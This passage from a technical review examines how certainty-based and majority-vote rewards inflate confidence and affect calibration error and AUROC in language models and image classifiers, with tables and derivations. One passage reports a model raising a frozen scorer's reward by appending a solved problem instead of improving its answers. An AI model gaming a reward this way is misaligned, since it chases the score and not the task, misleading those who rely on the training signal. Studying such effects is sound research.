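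He and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme version of this. They selected 32 problems for which the most common answer among 64 samples was usually wrong and had more than 40% of the votes, then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on them by majority vote. After 100 steps, none of the most common answers was right, while agreement among the samples kept growing. Near-total agreement on these wrong answers would mean an ECE close to 1. The model's accuracy still improved on two competition problem sets outside the training data, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

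In runs on 25 separate problems, confidence rose even on the three where the greedy answer changed. The answers to problems 76 and 131 went from wrong to right, and the answer to problem 420 went from right to wrong.

Such changes are possible because greedy decoding doesn't always find the response with the highest average log-probability, which was the reward in these runs. On problems 76 and 131, the highest-reward sample was usually right from the start, and training pulled the greedy answer towards it. On problem 420, the highest-reward sample alternated between right and wrong. All three changes therefore came from how the model already ranked its samples, with no outside correction.

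### Raising certainty without gaining skill

The derivations so far hold answer quality fixed while confidence grows. But a model's certainty score can also rise while its answers get worse, as happened in two of the runs by Zhao and colleagues.

In the run with a frozen scorer, the model could raise its score only by changing its text, which it did by appending a solved problem. In the run that maximised self-certainty directly, accuracy rose before it collapsed, which suggests that self-certainty carries some useful information about quality. But in this run gradient updates could also change the probabilities used to compute the score, so the score could rise even if the text stayed the same.

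Doubling every logit a model produces leaves the most probable token the same at each step, so greedy decoding gives the same answers with the same accuracy. But token-level confidence rises on every question, including those the model gets wrong. For example, a next-token distribution of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 becomes 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, and its self-certainty rises from 0.43 to 1.59.

### How training on many problems couples them

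Doubling the logits affects all questions at once. Smaller changes to a network's shared parameters can too, so a theory that treats each question separately is incomplete. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote for 600 steps, always with 32 problems per batch. Training on 128 or fewer distinct problems was stable, but with 512 or more the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The derivation for a single question does not predict such a threshold.

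Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes an explanation. The model has N problems, each with the same two possible answers, A and B. Each problem has a logit zᵢ, which gives A a probability of p = 1/(1 + exp(−zᵢ)). Part of the logit belongs to that problem alone, and part comes from a parameter that all the problems share, such as a general bias towards one answer. With majority votes of three samples, the average change in a problem's logit per update is

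Δzᵢ = (η/N) · F(zᵢ) + ηλ² · (average of F over all problems)

where F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), η is the step size and λ is the strength of the shared parameter. The term with 1/N makes each problem surer of the answer it already favours. It shrinks as N grows because each problem appears in training less often. The term with λ² pushes every problem towards the same answer, and it doesn't shrink with N.

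If the model leans towards A on half the problems and equally towards B on the other half, the shared pushes cancel. Random sampling will eventually tilt the balance, say towards A. The model then becomes more confident on the problems where it favours A and less confident on those where it favours B. While the favoured answers' probabilities are below about 0.79, F grows with confidence, so the A problems push harder, the B problems push less, and the tilt grows. Above that, F shrinks as confidence rises, and the tilt fades. With a larger training set, the model takes longer to settle on an answer to each problem, which gives a chance tilt more time to take over.

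In one of Ding's simulations, with λ = 0.1, favoured answers started at a probability of 0.62, and 80% of them were right. Below the threshold of about 536 problems, the majority-vote reward approached 1 while accuracy stayed near 0.80, so the model ended up overconfident by about 0.2. Above it, all problems converged to the same answer and accuracy fell to 0.50. The reward still approached 1, so the model ended up overconfident by about 0.5. The model would have become overconfident on each problem alone, and coupling makes this worse by adding wrong answers.

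Avoiding collapse doesn't preserve calibration. In the stable 32-problem runs of He and colleagues, agreement among samples quickly approached 100%, as the single-problem theorem predicts. Ding also describes a protective coupling, in which raising the model's confidence in its favoured answer to one problem also raises its confidence in its favoured answers to others. Problems then leave the undecided range sooner, which reduces the risk that they all converge to one answer. But the same equations imply that confidence grows faster whether the favoured answer is right or wrong.

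A test on a small network supports the mechanism. Ding trained Transformers, the type of network that underlies most language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. A version with no parameter that could push all answers the same way never collapsed. Adding such a parameter back restored the collapse, and making it stronger made collapse more frequent. In the ordinary version, collapse became more common as the number of training problems increased.

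Measurements taken before training correctly predicted whether a network would collapse in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One type of network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding also tested a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common overall. It stopped the Transformer from giving the same answer to everything, but the network still ended up confident, with accuracy at chance. None of these tests used a pretrained language model, so it remains unproven that this mechanism causes the threshold in Qwen3.

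Measurements on larger systems suggest that wrong votes often do little damage. Wilson and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that at practical batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest comes from other questions through shared parameters. Wrong votes therefore matter only to the extent that errors on many questions push the network in a common direction. Across five models, the errors were no more aligned with each other than random rewards would be. The majority-vote update agreed with the answer-key update as closely as two independent answer-key updates did with each other.

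This fits the early accuracy gains from label-free training and needn't conflict with later collapse. The agreement held at every checkpoint Wilson and Huang examined, but it concerns single updates. Full training with the answer key still ended with better majority accuracy on new questions. Small common errors could accumulate over a long run. Even with their most stable settings, He and colleagues saw majority-vote training collapse after about 1,000 steps.

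The finding changes the explanation for calibration loss more than it changes the risk. If a question's own vote has so little influence in large batches, the odds formula alone can't explain why the model becomes surer of a particular wrong answer. Most of that increase in confidence would have to come from updates on other questions, including ones where the vote was right.

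## Calibration error measured after certainty-based training

Researchers measured how entropy minimisation affects calibration in image classifiers several years before anyone measured it in language models. A classifier is the simpler case because it answers with the most probable class and uses that class's probability as its confidence. Training that lowers the entropy of the class probabilities therefore acts directly on the confidence. In a language model, the reward covers hundreds of next-token distributions, and only some of them are relevant to the answer.

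### Entropy minimisation in image classifiers

A classifier trained on clean photographs does badly on noisy or blurred ones. Test-time adaptation tries to improve its accuracy during use, without labels. The best-known method is Tent, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021. For each batch of test images, Tent takes a gradient step to lower the average entropy of the predictions, changing only the scale and shift parameters of the network's normalisation layers. Tent differentiates the entropy itself, so the network can lower it by enlarging its logits without changing any answer.

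Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, ran Tent on CIFAR-10C, a set of small corrupted pictures in ten classes, using only Gaussian noise. Calibration error rose steadily and had tripled by the end of the run. The type of noise never changed, so a shift in the images can't explain the rise. This control matters because calibration also varies without any training. When the same team showed a fixed model 15 corruptions in turn, its ECE fluctuated widely. However, the threefold figure comes from one corruption of one small dataset.

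A broader test gave more mixed results. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a vision transformer and ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, on ImageNet-C at its highest severity. ImageNet-C has 1,000 classes and 15 kinds of corruption, and the table gives averages over the 15 corruptions. Papers on image classifiers usually give ECE in percent, so 8.5% here is 0.085 on the scale used for language models.

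| Network | Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No adaptation | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| ResNet-50 | New normalisation statistics only | 33.7% | 2.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Tent | 43.1% | 8.5% |
| ResNet-50 | EATA | 48.4% | 14.3% |
| ResNet-50 | EATA-C | 49.5% | 5.7% |
| Vision transformer | No adaptation | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| Vision transformer | Tent | 53.9% | 8.8% |
| Vision transformer | EATA | 62.6% | 14.6% |
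| Vision transformer | EATA-C | 66.7% | 5.1% |

On the vision transformer, Tent raised average ECE slightly, with increases on ten of the 15 corruptions. On ResNet-50, Tent both minimises entropy and recomputes the means and variances in the normalisation layers from the test images. It lowered average ECE from 12.6% to 8.5%, but recomputing the statistics alone lowered it to 2.7%. Adding entropy minimisation raised accuracy by about nine percentage points and ECE by about six, so the overall drop in ECE doesn't show that entropy minimisation avoids overconfidence. The comparison is slightly uneven, because Tan and colleagues reset Tent after each corruption but didn't reset the method that only recomputes statistics.

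Even compared with the recomputed statistics, Tent lowered ECE on four of the 15 corruptions, all among the five on which it was most accurate. On contrast changes, where Tent was only 30% accurate, ECE rose from 7.6% to 21.9%.

This kind of overconfidence can arise without a long run in which a model keeps learning from its own mistakes. In *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the text prompt for each image. It makes several altered copies of the image, averages the model's most confident predictions and changes the prompt to lower the entropy of that average. It then resets the prompt for the next image.

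Certainty-based training raised CLIP's average accuracy over ten datasets from 63.4% to 64.6%, but it also raised average expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.7% to 11.7%. ECE rose on every dataset except Caltech101, a set of everyday objects on which accuracy was already above 90%. Choi and colleagues found that entropy fell by an average of 0.50 on correct predictions and 0.44 on incorrect ones, so the training increased CLIP's certainty almost equally on both.

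In *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared their method, AdaContrast, with SHOT, which combines entropy minimisation with training on the model's own predicted labels. On VisDA-C, a 12-class benchmark, SHOT ended with an ECE of 2.97% and AdaContrast with 0.65%. Chen and colleagues attribute AdaContrast's better calibration to its lack of a direct entropy term.

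The two methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the entropy term. AdaContrast also corrects its predicted labels by comparing similar images, and it trains the network to recognise altered copies of the same image. It was more accurate too, at 84.5% against 78.3%, and higher accuracy by itself reduces overconfidence. The difference in ECE is also small in absolute terms. An ECE of 2.97% means SHOT's average confidence was within three percentage points of its accuracy. SHOT's worst bin had a gap of 39 points, but that bin can hold at most 8% of the images, because a larger share would have pushed ECE above 2.97%.

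### What conservative variants change

EATA and EATA-C, both from Tan and colleagues, allow a cleaner comparison because they share a filter that skips unreliable or redundant images and a penalty for changing parameters that matter on clean images. EATA minimises entropy on the images that pass the filter. EATA-C instead runs a second version of the network with some layers left out and trains the two versions to agree. A further term lowers entropy when the two versions choose the same class and raises it when they choose different classes.

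With this objective, EATA-C had an ECE of 5.7% on ResNet-50 and 5.1% on the vision transformer, compared with more than 14% for EATA on both. Accuracy also rose, by one point on ResNet-50 and four points on the vision transformer. Filtering out uncertain images was therefore not enough to prevent overconfidence, but sometimes rewarding uncertainty greatly reduced it. EATA-C still had a higher ECE than recomputing normalisation statistics alone, though it was far more accurate.

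Choi and colleagues made a similar change to the objective for CLIP. Their objective pulls the prediction for the original image towards the average prediction over the altered copies, so the prediction stays uncertain when the copies disagree. Average ECE was 3.7%, lower than before any tuning, and accuracy was 65.7%. Entropy rose by 0.14 on wrong predictions and fell by 0.25 on right ones.

A third variant gives the classifier a way to express doubt. Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, treat exp(zₖ), where zₖ is the logit of class k, as a measure of the evidence for that class. With K classes and S = Σₖ exp(zₖ), COME defines

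bₖ = (exp(zₖ) − 1)/S  and  u = K/S

Here bₖ is the belief in class k and u is the remaining uncertainty. The K beliefs and u add up to 1. COME minimises the entropy of these K + 1 numbers, so the model can lower the entropy by moving all its belief to u, which amounts to declining to answer.

Pretrained classifiers tend to start with little weight on u, so minimising this entropy could simply push the leading class higher. COME therefore also blocks the gradient that flows through the length of the logit vector. This removes the direct incentive to enlarge all the logits and is meant to keep u close to its value in the original model.

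Holding u fixed puts a ceiling on confidence. The probability of class k is bₖ + u/K, and the beliefs bₖ add up to 1 − u, so if no logit is negative, no class can have a probability above 1 − u + u/K. With 1,000 classes and u = 0.5, the ceiling is about 0.5. The theorem in *COME* gives a much looser bound, which is practically 1 for 1,000 classes. The ceiling is low only for images on which the original model had little evidence for any class, so COME can't correct a model that was confidently wrong from the start.

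On ImageNet-C, replacing Tent's objective with COME raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 52.8% to 61.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from COME's restriction on logit length, which alone gave 60.9%, while its new entropy alone gave 52.7%. Combining the two helped more on the hardest corruption, where accuracy was 25.5% with the restriction alone and 51.7% with both.

The uncertainty results for COME use a false positive rate, which is the share of right answers that fall below the confidence threshold under which 95% of wrong answers fall. The rate was 67.5% without adaptation, 70.1% with Tent and 66.5% with COME. Like AUROC, it depends only on how confidence orders the answers, so COME's lower rate doesn't show that ECE fell. COME's confidence curves are much more conservative than Tent's, which suggests less overconfidence but doesn't measure it.

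The same experiments include a collapse much like those in language models. Under simulated snow, Tent's accuracy rose briefly and then fell, ending at 10.5%, compared with 24.5% without adaptation. Such collapses depend on the setup. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, Tent raised a vision transformer's accuracy on snow from 43.4% to 55.6%.

### Four label-free rewards on three language models

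The most direct evidence on language models is in an appendix to the *TTCL* paper, which appeared in October 2026. Zhang and colleagues, who developed TTCL as a way to calibrate models without labels, took trained models that another project had released and measured their calibration. The models started from Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each had trained on the same collection of about 14,100 mathematics problems, with one of four label-free rewards:

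- self-certainty, as in Intuitor
- negative entropy, as in RENT
- majority vote, as in TTRL
- Co-rewarding, a further method that uses majority answers as labels

The test problems were MATH500, 40 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), and 30 problems from each of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME. Each model answered each MATH500 problem once and every other problem eight times. A response's confidence was the mean probability of all its tokens. Zhang and colleagues chose this measure because most of the models came from base models, which aren't good at following instructions to state their confidence.

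Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then ECE. The last column is the mean confidence, averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Model and reward | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, before training | 58.8% / 0.347 | 38.4% / 0.541 | 10.0% / 0.826 | 4.2% / 0.876 | 6.3% / 0.861 | 0.926 |
| Self-certainty | 61.6% / 0.342 | 41.3% / 0.540 | 7.5% / 0.877 | 5.0% / 0.894 | 5.0% / 0.900 | 0.951 |
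| Negative entropy | 77.2% / 0.206 | 51.9% / 0.462 | 14.6% / 0.833 | 8.8% / 0.890 | 9.6% / 0.885 | 0.979 |
| Majority vote | 72.6% / 0.230 | 43.1% / 0.509 | 9.6% / 0.831 | 4.6% / 0.876 | 5.8% / 0.864 | 0.933 |
| Co-rewarding | 75.6% / 0.214 | 52.8% / 0.431 | 14.6% / 0.801 | 9.2% / 0.852 | 6.7% / 0.881 | 0.953 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, before training | 60.6% / 0.305 | 42.5% / 0.487 | 13.8% / 0.773 | 13.3% / 0.778 | 6.3% / 0.846 | 0.911 |
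| Self-certainty | 83.2% / 0.132 | 59.7% / 0.363 | 20.0% / 0.750 | 16.3% / 0.787 | 13.3% / 0.820 | 0.955 |
| Negative entropy | 79.0% / 0.177 | 57.5% / 0.388 | 14.2% / 0.818 | 14.2% / 0.813 | 9.2% / 0.866 | 0.960 |
| Majority vote | 78.2% / 0.180 | 57.2% / 0.380 | 12.1% / 0.822 | 7.5% / 0.862 | 6.3% / 0.875 | 0.946 |
| Co-rewarding | 81.0% / 0.157 | 60.6% / 0.350 | 15.0% / 0.797 | 11.3% / 0.834 | 11.7% / 0.829 | 0.952 |
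| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before training | 35.2% / 0.514 | 24.1% / 0.615 | 6.7% / 0.766 | 0.0% / 0.828 | 0.8% / 0.825 | 0.843 |
| Self-certainty | 47.0% / 0.428 | 25.0% / 0.637 | 6.7% / 0.807 | 0.4% / 0.865 | 0.4% / 0.863 | 0.879 |
| Negative entropy | 31.0% / 0.589 | 15.6% / 0.730 | 5.0% / 0.815 | 0.4% / 0.866 | 0.8% / 0.850 | 0.876 |
| Majority vote | 42.0% / 0.470 | 25.6% / 0.619 | 7.5% / 0.781 | 0.4% / 0.846 | 0.8% / 0.838 | 0.864 |
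| Co-rewarding | 46.4% / 0.426 | 28.4% / 0.561 | 7.1% / 0.743 | 0.0% / 0.813 | 1.3% / 0.801 | 0.835 |

The two certainty-based rewards, self-certainty and negative entropy, were tested on three models and five benchmarks, giving 30 comparisons with the model before training. Confidence rose in all 30, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose in 19 and fell in 11.

Majority vote raised confidence in 14 of its 15 comparisons. Across all 15, ECE rose in nine, fell in five and stayed the same in one. Co-rewarding did best, with ECE falling in 12 of 15 comparisons. On Llama, confidence also fell on four of the five benchmarks.

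Certainty-based rewards didn't always produce worse calibration than majority vote. On every benchmark, self-certainty had a lower ECE than majority vote with Qwen3-8B-Base but a higher ECE with Qwen3-4B-Base.

### Why ECE can fall while confidence rises

ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. It equals that difference when every bin is off in the same direction, since then no gaps cancel. In all 75 cells of the table, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy to within 0.001. The models were therefore overconfident in practically every bin, and

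change in ECE = change in confidence − change in accuracy

With confidence rising in every comparison, ECE could fall only where accuracy rose by more. The next table splits up five of the changes.

| Model, reward and benchmark | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, self-certainty, MATH500 | +0.053 | +0.226 | −0.173 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, self-certainty, MATH500 | +0.023 | +0.028 | −0.005 |
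| Qwen3-8B-Base, negative entropy, AIME 2024 | +0.049 | +0.004 | +0.045 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, self-certainty, AIME 2024 | +0.026 | −0.025 | +0.051 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, negative entropy, MATH500 | +0.033 | −0.042 | +0.075 |

In the top row, ECE fell from 0.305 to 0.132 only because accuracy rose to 83.2%. Confidence also rose, and if it had stayed at 0.911, the gap between confidence and accuracy would have been 0.079. In the fourth row, ECE rose from 0.826 to 0.877, about half from higher confidence and half from lower accuracy. In the bottom row, training made the model less accurate and more confident, and ECE rose from 0.514 to 0.589.

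ECE mostly fell on the easier problems and rose on the harder ones. On MATH500 and AMC, the two certainty-based rewards raised confidence by an average of 0.040 and accuracy by 0.092, and ECE fell in nine of 12 comparisons. On the three AIME sets, they also raised confidence by an average of 0.040, but accuracy rose by only 0.016, and ECE rose in 16 of 18 comparisons. Confidence rose by the same amount despite the different accuracy gains, as one would expect from a reward that never checks the answers.

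ECE fell by an average of 0.006 across the 30 comparisons, so by this measure certainty-based training doesn't worsen calibration error in general. In the table, training raised confidence everywhere, and its effect on ECE depended on how much accuracy improved. Different test problems would have given a different number of rises and falls in ECE.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also warns that, in reinforcement learning generally, ECE can fall simply because accuracy improves. It adds positive calibration error, which includes only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure helps when some bins are underconfident, but it would make little difference here because nearly every bin was already overconfident. It would also still fall whenever accuracy rose. Reporting the changes in confidence and accuracy separately is more useful.

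### The limits of mean token probability

Mean token probability is a crude estimate of whether an answer is right. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base had nearly the same mean confidence on MATH500 (0.911) and AIME 2026 (0.908), although it got 61% right on MATH500 and only 6% on AIME 2026.

Most tokens in a mathematical solution are easy to predict from the text before them, whether the solution is right or wrong, because they repeat the question, copy numbers from the previous line or complete common phrases. Qwen3-8B-Base would have needed a mean token probability of about 0.06 to be calibrated on AIME 2026. A model that uncertain would in effect choose among 16 equally likely tokens at every step and write gibberish. Measuring confidence by mean token probability therefore almost guaranteed high ECE on hard problems, so the high ECE is weak evidence about whether a model could recognise its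 own mistakes.

Changes in ECE are more meaningful than its level, but they also have problems. All three models began with confidence above 0.8 on every benchmark, and the Qwen models began above 0.9. Higher confidence could therefore add at most about 0.09 to a Qwen model's ECE, while changes in accuracy could move it much further.

This compression also hides how much the distributions sharpened. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base gave an average of 7.4% of the probability at each step to tokens other than the one it wrote. Training on negative entropy cut that by more than two-thirds, to 2.1%, but the confidence score rose by only 0.053.

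Part of the rise in mean token probability may be unrelated to the model's answers. Certainty-based rewards can make text more repetitive and remove words of hesitation, and either change raises mean token probability. Measuring only the final answer would avoid some of this effect. Answer frequency would better test whether the model had become more certain of its answers, but the comparison doesn't include it.

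The AIME results are also noisy. On the 2024 problems, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 10.0% to 7.5% under self-certainty, or from 24 correct responses out of 240 to 18. With only 30 distinct problems, a drop of that size could easily be chance. In the overall count, two of the 11 falls in ECE and two of the 19 rises are tiny, at less than 0.01.

The 30 comparisons are also not independent. They come from six trained models, one for each pairing of a starting model with a certainty-based reward, and each model was tested on five benchmarks. A second training run with the same reward might have gained more or less accuracy. The rise in confidence is harder to attribute to chance, since it occurred in all six models and on every benchmark.

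### Stated confidence

No one seems to have published measurements of stated confidence after training on self-certainty or negative entropy. The closest results come from other experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which models trained on majority answers and stated their confidence in writing after each answer.

One model was rewarded only for its answers, not for its stated confidence. Its accuracy held up, but its calibration was substantially worse than that of a model also rewarded for matching its stated confidence to answer frequency. Because this compares two trained models, it doesn't establish whether majority-vote training made the calibration of stated confidence worse than it was before training.

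Another experiment used the majority answer to reward both the model's answer and its stated confidence. The model earned more for stating a confidence near 1 when its answer matched the majority and near 0 when it didn't. The table shows the ECE of stated confidence before and after this training. Natural Questions is a set of factual questions from real search queries.

| Model | AMC | AIME 2024 | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
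|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 0.383 | 0.739 | 0.859 | 0.831 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 0.158 | 0.595 | 0.836 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 0.338 | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.822 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 0.249 | 0.450 | 0.751 | 0.847 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in six of the eight cases, mostly on mathematics. On the factual questions, where accuracy stayed below 16%, ECE remained above 0.75. The training rewarded the stated number directly, so these results don't show what a certainty-based reward would do.

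A certainty-based reward applied to ordinary solutions would affect stated confidence only indirectly, because the model uses shared parameters to write solutions and to state its confidence. Stated confidence could rise, fall or stay the same. In some models it has little room to rise. Before any of this training, for example, Qwen3-4B stated an average confidence of 0.984 on MATH500, where 81% of its answers were right, and 0.979 on AIME 2025, where 16% were. Even a rise to 1.0 would add only about 0.02 to ECE. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stated about 0.86 on both sets, so a test on that model could detect a larger increase.

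## Whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones

The strongest defence of certainty-based rewards is that the confidence they inflate can still be useful. If confidence stays higher on right answers than on wrong ones, a user can still rank answers by it, discard the lowest-ranked and correct the inflation with a few labelled examples. Expected calibration error (ECE) can't test this defence because it measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, not whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

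The odds formula for majority-vote training partly supports the defence. Each full round multiplies the odds of every majority answer by the same factor, so these answers keep the same order when ranked by share. In the earlier example with shares of 0.8 and 0.4, three rounds raised ECE from 0 to 0.36 but left AUROC at 0.71.

Before a model is rewarded for its own certainty, ranking its answers by confidence helps separate right from wrong. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) compares ways of scoring MATH500 solutions without training a separate reward model. Confidence separated right from wrong solutions better than a language model acting as judge, which tended to give high scores. It also did better than perplexity, which uses the probabilities of all tokens, including many that are irrelevant to whether the solution is right.

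### Intuitor's test on MATH500

Zhao and colleagues used a Mann–Whitney U test to compare the self-certainty of right and wrong MATH500 responses after training. Dividing U by the number of right–wrong pairs gives AUROC. A common effect size for the test is the rank-biserial correlation, r = 2 · AUROC − 1, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect separation.

The model trained with Intuitor had the lowest p-values and the largest effect size, ahead of the model trained by GRPO with the answer key. It also had higher self-certainty overall. Confidence scores can therefore be inflated and still tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, as the defence requires.

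The test provides no evidence about calibration because it uses only ranks. Adding 10 to every score would leave the result unchanged. Measuring calibration would also require converting self-certainty into a probability that can be compared with accuracy. A low p-value doesn't imply strong separation either. With 300 right and 200 wrong responses, an AUROC of only 0.6 gives a p-value of about 0.00015.

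Another limitation is that the test pools responses to different problems. If each problem contributed one greedily decoded response, as in the team's other evaluations, every pair compared answers to two different problems. A model that is more confident on easy problems would then score well, even if its confidence didn't separate right from wrong answers to the same problem. GRPO only compares responses to the same problem, so the test is weak evidence that self-certainty rewards the right responses during training.

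### The opposite result on programming problems

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study with two of the same authors, found the reverse. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems, using different rewards. After 105 steps, they sampled eight solutions to each LiveCodeBench problem and used the rank-biserial correlation to measure how well certainty separated right solutions from wrong ones. It separated them better in the model trained on verified test results than in the model trained on self-certainty, on all four certainty measures. Separation was also worse in models trained on negative entropy, average log-probability or the top-two gap than in the model trained on test results. Certainty had risen on both right and wrong solutions, and the two distributions overlapped more.

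By step 100, the average response of the certainty-trained models had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while the model trained on test results still wrote about 5,300. The certainty-trained models had therefore largely stopped reasoning at length when they were tested. Intuitor's standard run on MATH lasted only 58 steps and included a KL penalty, which Jin and colleagues left out. The two studies also differ in task and starting model, so we can't tell which difference reversed the result.

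### Better calibration from a confidence gap

RLSF, which van Niekerk and colleagues introduced in July 2025, challenges the overconfidence findings more directly, because it rewards confidence and often improves calibration. It ranks responses from a frozen copy of the starting model by the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, measured within the answer. To find the answer in a response, the software adds "So the answer is", lets the model complete the sentence and searches the response for the same text.

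The reward model R learns from pairs of these responses by minimising

−log σ(R(response with the larger gap) − R(response with the smaller gap))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The loss is small when R gives the more confident response a much higher score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO derives, then trains the language model to write responses that R scores highly. A second version skips the reward model and trains on the ranked pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO).

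The tests were arithmetic word problems (MultiArith and GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA and ARC Easy). Each cell gives accuracy followed by ECE, which van Niekerk and colleagues computed from the answer tokens.

| Model and test | Before | RLSF with PPO | RLSF with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiArith | 79.4% / 0.208 | 78.1% / 0.184 | 71.6% / 0.251 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 53.7% / 0.429 | 58.6% / 0.419 | 50.7% / 0.382 |
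| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1% / 0.074 | 98.8% / 0.078 | 96.1% / 0.105 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6% / 0.122 | 88.1% / 0.125 | 84.7% / 0.174 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% / 0.251 | 61.1% / 0.196 | 59.8% / 0.309 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0% / 0.161 | 97.0% / 0.051 | 97.1% / 0.188 |

ECE fell in four of the six cases with PPO but rose in five with DPO, although both versions learn from the same kind of ranking. Ranking responses by confidence is therefore not enough to improve calibration.

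The largest improvement was on ARC Easy, where the model started out underconfident and the reward helped by raising its confidence. Gemma 2 already answered 97.0% of these questions correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.03 of its initial ECE of 0.161. The rest must have come from bins where confidence was below accuracy. The figures imply that average confidence was at most 0.87 before training and at least 0.92 afterwards.

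Higher accuracy may explain two of the other improvements. Phi-2's ECE fell by 0.055 while its accuracy rose by 0.067, and Qwen's ECE on GSM8K fell by 0.009 while its accuracy rose by 0.05. MultiArith was the only dataset on which Qwen's ECE fell (by 0.024) despite slightly lower accuracy.

RLSF's design also limits confidence inflation. With a frozen scorer, the model can't raise its reward just by sharpening its own probabilities, and because the gap is measured only over the answer, padding doesn't improve a response's rank. In one multiple-choice example, the model chose the same wrong option before and after training, but that option's probability fell from 0.993 to 0.712, while the right option's rose from 0.004 to 0.138.

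These ECE figures don't measure whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The closest evidence is a test of the reward models on pairs of responses to the same mathematics question, in which human annotators had marked one response as better. The reward models scored that response higher in 76% of pairs when built from Qwen and 81% when built from Gemma, compared with 97% for two reward models trained on human preferences. The answer gap therefore contains some information about which response to a question is better, but the test doesn't show whether the trained language model's own confidence still does.

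### An image classifier with poor ordering

In *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, Lee, Das and colleagues (2023) ran Tent for much longer than usual, taking the classifier through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C 50 times without a reset. Its error rate rose from 12.6% in the first round to 45.8% in the last. Without adaptation, the error rate was 18.3%.

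After the 50 rounds, the adapted model's confidence was not much better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 58.29 on a scale of 0 to 100, where chance is 50. Lee and colleagues also tested the change in confidence. For the class the original model had preferred, they subtracted the original model's probability from the adapted model's. This difference separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUROC of 89.42.

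Lee and colleagues attribute this to many images updating the same parameters. Entropy minimisation pushes towards higher confidence in the leading class on every image, but an update for one image also changes the predictions on others. Among images with the same predicted class, the gradients from correct predictions pointed in similar directions, and the gradients from wrong predictions were less aligned with them. The combined update therefore tended to raise confidence on correctly classified images, while confidence in the originally predicted class fell on most misclassified ones.

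Part of the advantage may be almost automatic. The rise in error implies that the original model had correctly classified at least 60% of the images the adapted model ended up getting wrong. When the adapted model switches from a right class to a wrong one, the original class usually loses probability, so the difference detects the switch even if the adapted model is very sure of its new answer. The comparison also covers only the model after 50 rounds, so it shows that the ordering was poor by then but not how much it had worsened.

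The difference was still useful for training. When Lee and colleagues applied Tent only to images on which confidence in the original class hadn't fallen, the error rate in the last round was 14.1% instead of 45.8%.

### What happens as every confidence approaches 1

If every confidence reaches exactly 1, confidence can no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. Every pair of one right and one wrong answer is tied, so AUROC is 0.5 whatever the accuracy.

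Confidence scores that are all close to 1 can still separate right answers from wrong ones, because AUROC depends on the order of the scores and ignores the size of the differences. The odds formula preserves this order after any finite number of rounds and loses it only in the limit.

Confidence measured from a limited number of samples loses the separation between right and wrong answers before the model's exact answer probabilities do. Suppose the majority answer has a share of 0.998 on every question the model gets right and 0.985 on every question it gets wrong, the two ends of the range that He and colleagues measured after 50 steps on single problems. The exact shares separate right from wrong perfectly. But with 32 samples per question, all the samples agree on 94% of the right questions and 62% of the wrong ones. About 60% of right–wrong pairs are tied, and the AUROC of the measured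 answer frequency is about 0.66.

### How optimisation can reverse the ordering

Confidence can also rank answers wrongly well before it reaches 1. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-question example in which training on self-certainty first improves accuracy and then drives it toward 0. The possible answers are B, C and W, and only C is right. Responses with answer W always have the highest self-certainty, then those with C, then those with B. Training multiplies the starting probabilities of B, C and W by 1, e^θ and e^(2θ), where θ grows as training continues, and then rescales them to add up to 1.

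The last column gives the AUROC of self-certainty among sampled responses. It equals p(B)/(p(B) + p(W)), because a right response scores higher than every B and lower than every W.

| θ | p(B), wrong | p(C), right | p(W), wrong | AUROC |
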